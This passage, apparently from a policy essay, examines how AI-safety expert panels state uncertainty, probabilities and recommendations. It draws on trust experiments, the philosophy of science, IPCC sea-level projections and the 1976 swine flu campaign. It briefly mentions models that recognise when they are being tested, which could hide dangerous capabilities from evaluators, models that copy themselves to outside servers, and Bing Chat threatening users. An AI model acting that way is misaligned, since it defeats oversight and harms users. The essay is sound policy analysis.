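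Forecasting a date carries an extra danger because the date can pass without the predicted event. If a panel forecasts dangerous systems by 2028 and none has appeared by 2030, opponents will quote the forecast for years. All the experiments described here measured trust soon after people read a statement, so they can't show how people react once a prediction fails. Giving a range of dates with probabilities would limit the damage and make the panel's record easier to judge, which could increase trust if the forecasts turned out well.

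The evidence gives scientists a reason to be careful about which pause policy they endorse, but it doesn't justify a general rule against endorsing one. They might lose little trust by endorsing a proposal that only requires companies to stop under stated conditions. They could lose more by endorsing an immediate worldwide halt, especially among people who use AI in their work and would have to do without better versions.

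Most of the public probably has no firm view on a rule about model weights, because the subject is technical, but the policy could still become attached to a party. The Trump administration favours open models, so some Americans might read a call for restrictions as an attack on the president. Their reaction could then be closer to the one Zhang measured than to the mild response to Dr Wilson's views on coal. A pause could become partisan in the same way. Scientists can't fully prevent this through careful wording, because politicians also decide which issues to fight over.

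Judging a company resembles endorsing a candidate because both take sides among named rivals. Zhang wanted later researchers to test whether *Nature* would have lost as much trust if it had criticised the Trump administration without endorsing anyone. The result would also be the closest available evidence of how criticising a company affects trust in scientists. Fewer people identify with an AI developer than with a political party, so the reaction might be milder. Until someone runs the test, concern about trust isn't a reason to name companies or to leave them out.

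### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment would give every participant the same one-page summary of AI risks from the same international panel, followed by one of seven endings:

- expert opinion on the danger "varies greatly"
- the range of the members' estimates of the probability of catastrophe
- the range of dates by which they expect dangerous systems
- a call to halt work on any model that can copy itself to outside servers
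- a call for an immediate pause
- a call to keep the weights of models above a stated danger level private
- the name of a company whose model failed a safety test

Researchers would compare each of the other endings with "varies greatly". They should measure trust in the panel and in AI scientists generally, with separate questions about competence, honesty and objectivity. They could also copy Zhang's method and offer participants the panel's advice on an unrelated subject, to see who still wants it. A second questionnaire a month later would show whether any loss of trust lasted.

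The experiment would need roughly 9,800 people, fewer than Gilardi and Hoes recruited. The endorsement in Zhang's study reduced Trump supporters' trust in US scientists by about 0.15 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, researchers need about 700 people in each group they compare, and seven endings with supporters of two parties make 14 groups.

Researchers could test the role of expectations by telling half the participants beforehand that the panel makes recommendations and the other half that it only summarises research. If trust fell only in the second group, a panel could avoid most of the loss of trust by being open about its role.

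Such a survey would still miss the people whose trust matters most to a consensus document: the officials who are its main readers and the scientists whose respect its contributors need. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes a concern about credibility that includes the fear that colleagues will doubt a researcher's ability to produce objective work. A smaller experiment with civil servants and AI researchers would detect only larger effects, but a panel should want to know about those first. A call for a pause might not affect voters' trust in the panel but greatly reduce the trust of the governments that nominate its advisers.

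## Whether expert panels should withhold judgement

Some people would object on principle to scientists calling for a pause, even if it didn't reduce trust in them. Scientists know more than others about what AI systems can do, but they have no special authority to decide which risks a society should run. Voters elect governments to make that choice, so on this view a panel should report the facts and leave the judgement to governments, which are accountable for it.

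*Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?* reports interviews with climate scientists who had written for the IPCC. The scientists accepted the value-free ideal, which holds that moral and political values should play no part in justifying a scientific finding, and applied it to both their advice and their public statements. But the ideal was hard to reconcile with their views on scientists' moral responsibility and their aim of being useful to policymakers.

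The objection works only if scientists can separate the facts from judgements about risk, and philosophers have long disputed whether they can.

### How sure is sure enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that value judgements are part of science itself. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

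A chemist certifying that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison needs much stronger evidence than an inspector passing a batch of belt buckles. Rudner also wondered how improbable an uncontrollable chain reaction had to be before the Manhattan Project scientists would set off the first atomic bomb, and whether they had consciously asked themselves the question in that form.

His argument applies directly to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues accept the hypothesis that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control, and a mistake here could be very serious. They also warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The claim about current systems may well be right, but the summary gives no level of confidence for it. By making the claim, the panel commits itself to a reassuring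 view of the present instead of withholding judgement, while leaving the likelihood of future danger open.

### Leaving the decision to others

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Their proper task, he argued, is to assign probabilities, and other people can decide what to do with them.

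One of his examples is a batch of polio vaccine. Technicians test a sample, find no active virus, and estimate the probability that the whole batch is safe. Whether that probability is high enough depends on who will receive the vaccine. It might be high enough for pet monkeys but too low for children, and the recipient is not part of the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus".

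Suppose, for illustration, that the tests leave a 0.1% chance that the batch is contaminated. If a contaminated batch would do monkeys 100 times as much harm as a clean one would do good, vaccinating them is worthwhile if the chance of contamination is below about 1%. If it would do children 10,000 times as much harm as a clean one would do good, the chance must be below about 0.01%. The same evidence therefore justifies vaccinating the monkeys but not the children, so the technicians cannot give one answer that suits everyone.

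Jeffrey's view supports a panel's refusal to say whether AI development is too dangerous to continue, because the panel's readers face different decisions with different stakes. But the panel must then supply the probabilities, which Jeffrey considered the scientists' job, and the AI documents omit the most important ones.

Some experts would say that no meaningful probability exists. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence because there are no past data to calibrate them. Narayanan was a senior adviser to the 2026 International AI Safety Report and Kapoor belonged to its writing group, so a proposal to include such an estimate would probably have met resistance.

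Jeffrey acknowledged that the most influential statisticians of his day thought that in many cases nobody could justify a numerical probability. One of them, Abraham Wald, proposed the minimax rule, under which one chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. The rule requires no probabilities for the competing hypotheses. Jeffrey called it a counsel of extreme pessimism.

Suppose the worst result of continuing AI development is human extinction and the worst result of a halt is lost economic growth. The minimax rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, then recommends a halt, however improbable extinction may be. Narayanan and Kapoor reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same lack of data, because they think policymakers should not act on speculative estimates. Leaving out the probability therefore doesn't make a panel's advice neutral, since readers still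 have to choose a rule for acting without one, and that choice can decide whether development stops.

### How values return

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that this acceptance also requires a value judgement. A follower of Jeffrey can answer that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it. Someone who privately thinks there is a 30% chance of rain doesn't first have to decide whether the evidence for "30%" is good enough.

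Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. One difficulty is that their beliefs may not fit the scale on which they have to report. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, has a boundary between likelihood classes at 5%. If panel members think the risk of some AI disaster lies between 3% and 8%, they still have to pick a class. Choosing the lower one could lead ministers to prepare too little, and choosing the higher one could lead them to spend too much. The evidence doesn't settle the choice, so the members have to judge which mistake would be worse.

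A panel can avoid this problem by printing "3 to 8%". It would still make other choices, such as which experts to ask, but the size of their effect matters. The philosopher Wendy Parker makes this point in reply to her colleague Eric Winsberg, who argued that social values unavoidably influence the probabilities scientists derive from climate models. Her objections do not wholly defeat his argument, but they suggest that he exaggerates the influence. If value judgements moved a panel's estimate from 5% to 6%, that would be a poor reason to withhold it when published opinions on AI catastrophe range from below 1% to above 90%.

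Gregor Betz defends the value-free ideal without relying on probabilities. He argues that scientists who are unsure of a claim can add conditions to it or widen its range until nobody could reasonably doubt it. Once the claim is as safe as "coal burns", they no longer have to weigh the consequences of being wrong. He cites the IPCC as an organisation that works this way. In reply, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims and so has not avoided the problem.

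The AI documents already hedge in roughly the way Betz recommends. Hardly anyone could dispute, for example, that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly". But a statement weak enough to be beyond dispute may also be too weak to help anyone decide. Betz's method can keep values out of each claim, but it cannot keep them out of scientists' choice of which safe claims to include. "Nobody has ruled out that AI will cause human extinction" and "no AI system has come close to causing human extinction" are both very safe, yet a summary that opened with the first would leave a different impression from one that opened with the second.

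### Advocates and brokers

In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. offers a different way to respect the authority of elected governments. He distinguishes scientists who advocate one option from honest brokers, who set out the range of options and their likely consequences so that policymakers can choose by their own values. In his analogy, an advocate recommends one restaurant to a visitor, while a broker describes all the restaurants in town. He thinks a group of experts with different views can fill the broker's role better than one person.

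Pielke objects most to scientists who promote a policy while claiming only to report the science. People can disagree about whether a scientist has done this. In 2010 he accused the climate scientists James Hansen and Stephen Schneider of mixing political advocacy with objective science in their books. Betz (2010), in *Is scientific climate policy advice paradoxical and undemocratic?*, called his allegations "highly misguided".

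The *Science* paper openly advocates a set of policies. The other two documents decline to advocate any, which raises the question, under Pielke's distinction, of whether they serve as brokers instead.

Neither the 2026 International AI Safety Report nor the Singapore Consensus takes a position on pausing AI development. The report's executive summary covers testing, incident reporting, safeguards, open-weight models and society's resilience, but it never mentions a pause. The Singapore Consensus leaves out policy. A minister who wanted to compare a six-month stop on large training runs with a licensing scheme would not find that comparison in either document or in the *Science* paper.

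The documents come closer to brokering policy options when they discuss open weights. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) sets out the degrees of access and the benefits and dangers of openness, so readers learn what to consider when choosing a policy. But a broker would also estimate each policy's effects, such as how much misuse a one-year delay in release might prevent and how much research it would hold up.

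### The sea-level range of 2007

Climate scientists have seen how a cautious omission can mislead. In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. The range covered six emissions scenarios, with a rise of 0.18 to 0.38 metres in the lowest and 0.26 to 0.59 metres in the highest. The projections included the expansion of seawater as it warms and the melting of glaciers and ice sheets.

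Ice sheets also lose mass when their glaciers slide faster into the sea. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speeding up, but models could not reproduce the acceleration well. The IPCC therefore assumed that ice would keep flowing at the rates observed from 1993 to 2003. It found no adequate basis in the published research for estimating a rapid acceleration, so it left that possibility out of the range.

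They disclosed the omission in the heading above the figures, which described the range as excluding future rapid changes in ice flow. In the text, they explained that the upper figures would rise by another 0.1 to 0.2 metres if the flow increased in proportion to warming, and that they could not exclude larger values or give an upper bound.

Even so, a hurried reader could easily mistake 0.59 metres for the worst case. The IPCC's 2001 report had given a range of 0.09 to 0.88 metres. The two reports had similar central estimates but used different end dates and methods, so it was misleading to compare their top figures, which appeared to show a fall of a third. But a range in a table is easier to remember and repeat than the explanation of what it excludes.

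The disclosure meant that careful readers were not misled, but it didn't solve the problem of an engineer who had to decide how high to build a sea wall. She might have planned for 0.59 metres if she read only the table. If she read the full text, she would have learned that the rise could be higher, but would have found no maximum to plan for.

Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised the IPCC's approach in *The Limits of Consensus*, published in *Science* in September 2007. They argued that seeking consensus draws attention to the outcomes scientists can most easily agree on, and that the resulting numbers become fixed in policymakers' minds. They said governments already had a consensus that the climate was warming, and now needed a fuller account of the uncertainty, including unlikely but severe outcomes. They suggested that the IPCC use structured expert judgement where models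 fell short and describe the range of views among its authors.

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer proposed a broader explanation for cautious estimates, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint, scepticism and a lack of emotion, so dramatic results make them uneasy and they demand more evidence for them than for less dramatic ones. Their estimates may therefore be too mild even without pressure from politicians or industry. The researchers compared earlier climate projections with what happened later and found that several had been too cautious.

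These cases make it plausible that scientists' estimates tend to be too cautious, but they don't show how strong the tendency is or whether it exists in other fields. Some projections have also been too high. In 1990 the IPCC projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued unchecked, and the actual rate has been closer to 0.2°C, partly because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than the scenario assumed. In AI research, dramatic warnings can win scientists attention and may make a company's products seem powerful. A panel should therefore check whether its estimates are consistently too high or too low, but it shouldn't raise them all on the assumption that they are too cautious.

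The IPCC's 2021 report presented the ice sheets better. It gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It also warned that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, and attached low confidence to that figure. The engineer now had a severe case to plan for and knew how weak the evidence for it was. The report drew on 14 more years of research, but the IPCC could have used the same format in 2007.

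### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments must choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late to act. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The report concentrates on emerging risks because the dilemma is most acute where scientists understand least. It summarises the evidence and identifies the gaps, which helps governments see the dilemma, but it does not tell them how much evidence is enough.

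The Singapore contributors described the dilemma differently in each edition. In 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that waiting could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce a risk. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that waiting can lead to the "systematic neglect of certain risks", citing the 2025 paper by Casper and colleagues. Stephen Casper was a lead writer of the 2026 edition, so the citation isn't independent support. Both editions recommend more transparency and early risk assessment.

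Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of evidence favours inaction because the available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A tester can easily spot a chatbot that insults an ethnic group, but subtle prejudice in how it describes people takes more work to detect.

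A lack of past disasters can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before its tenth launch ended in disaster in 1986. If every launch had carried a 10% risk of disaster, nine in a row would still have succeeded 39% of the time (0.9^9). Nine successes were therefore weak evidence that the shuttle was safe, and a few years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence that systems more capable than today's will be safe.

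Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. This history is a reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it doesn't show that people who want more evidence about AI are acting in bad faith. Casper and colleagues criticize a 2024 article in which 17 academics argue that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse, and point out that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. Dawn Song, another of the 17, had signed the *Science* paper a few months earlier. Her two signatures are compatible because many of the measures in the *Science* paper are easy to reverse.

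Casper and colleagues accept part of the opposing view. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. They concede that limited evidence can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 examples of process rules, including the registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. By its count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one.

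A panel that accepted this argument could recommend incident reporting without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. The argument gives less support for a pause or a ban on releasing weights, which are mostly substantive rules. Casper and colleagues also dismiss the burden of registration too quickly when they call it negligible compared with large-scale risks from AI. Almost any burden looks negligible beside a catastrophe, so the same comparison could justify any amount of paperwork. They would need to show that each rule yields enough useful information to justify its burden.

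The 1976 campaign against swine flu shows how an early commitment can go wrong. That February, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that experts feared was similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. In a memo, the head of the Centers for Disease Control called a widespread outbreak a strong possibility but gave no probability. In March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The expected epidemic never came, and in December officials suspended the programme after reports of a rare paralysing illness among the more than 40 million people who had been vaccinated.

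Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg studied the campaign on behalf of the US government and published *The Swine Flu Affair* in 1978. They faulted officials for deciding more than they had to at that stage, for failing to prepare to change course, and for paying too little attention to the long-term credibility of public health institutions. Officials decided to order the vaccine and to give it to people at the same time, when they could have ordered it in the spring and waited for signs of an epidemic before giving it to anyone.

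This is a good argument against an immediate, open-ended halt to AI development based on one alarming result. If the danger didn't appear, people might ignore the next warning, and officials who had staked their reputations on the halt would be slow to lift it. It is a much weaker argument against publishing a probability. If officials had attached a figure to "strong possibility", ministers could have asked whether that probability justified vaccinating everyone and what evidence would lower it.

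### Between silence and a single verdict

The committee that sets US interest rates has to reach a joint decision, but it also shows how its participants disagree. Four times a year it publishes their individual forecasts without names. When members vote against a decision, the committee names them in its statement and explains what they would have preferred. AI panels could adopt both practices.

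A panel could publish its members' estimates without agreeing on a number, but the members would have to agree on the exact event, the period and the assumptions, which could be difficult. A member who fears a gradual transfer of power to machines would want a broader definition of loss of control than one who fears a sudden takeover. Members who consider such probabilities meaningless should be able to decline, and the panel should say how many did, because the median would describe only those who gave estimates.

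Minority statements would reduce the most reluctant author's power to block a sentence. If dissenters could write their own paragraph, 20 of 25 authors might recommend halting work on models that copy themselves to outside servers, and the other five could explain why they disagreed. The panel would no longer appear united, and companies opposed to the recommendation would quote the dissenters. Printing the number of authors on each side would make it harder to present a small minority as half the profession. But some members might leave rather than put their names on a document whose main recommendation they reject, and government nominees might be afraid to dissent in public.

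A panel could also present several options and explain which conditions favour each. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, recommends that advisers state the social goals behind their advice as separate premises, without endorsing them, and prepare several policy packages that serve different goals. The following example shows how such advice could look for an open-weight model that might help novices make biological weapons.

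| Option | Conditions that favour it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | Similar models are already available and the new one adds little risk | Any chance to withdraw the model if it proves dangerous |
| Wait a year and review | Better tests or defences are likely within the year | A year of open research and commercial use |
| Give only approved researchers access | The model greatly increases what novices can do | Independence from the company that approves them |

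Members who disagree about how much freedom is worth could still accept every row of the table if they agreed on the likely effects of each option and on which options to include. The evidence on some of those effects is poor. The choice of options matters because leaving out one extreme, such as a permanent ban or immediate publication, would bias the table towards the other.

Governments could tell an expert panel which goals to assume and which options to compare. Its members would then have to agree on less, but the panel would depend more on the governments sponsoring it. If they never asked about a pause in AI development, the panel would have to raise the option itself or leave it out.
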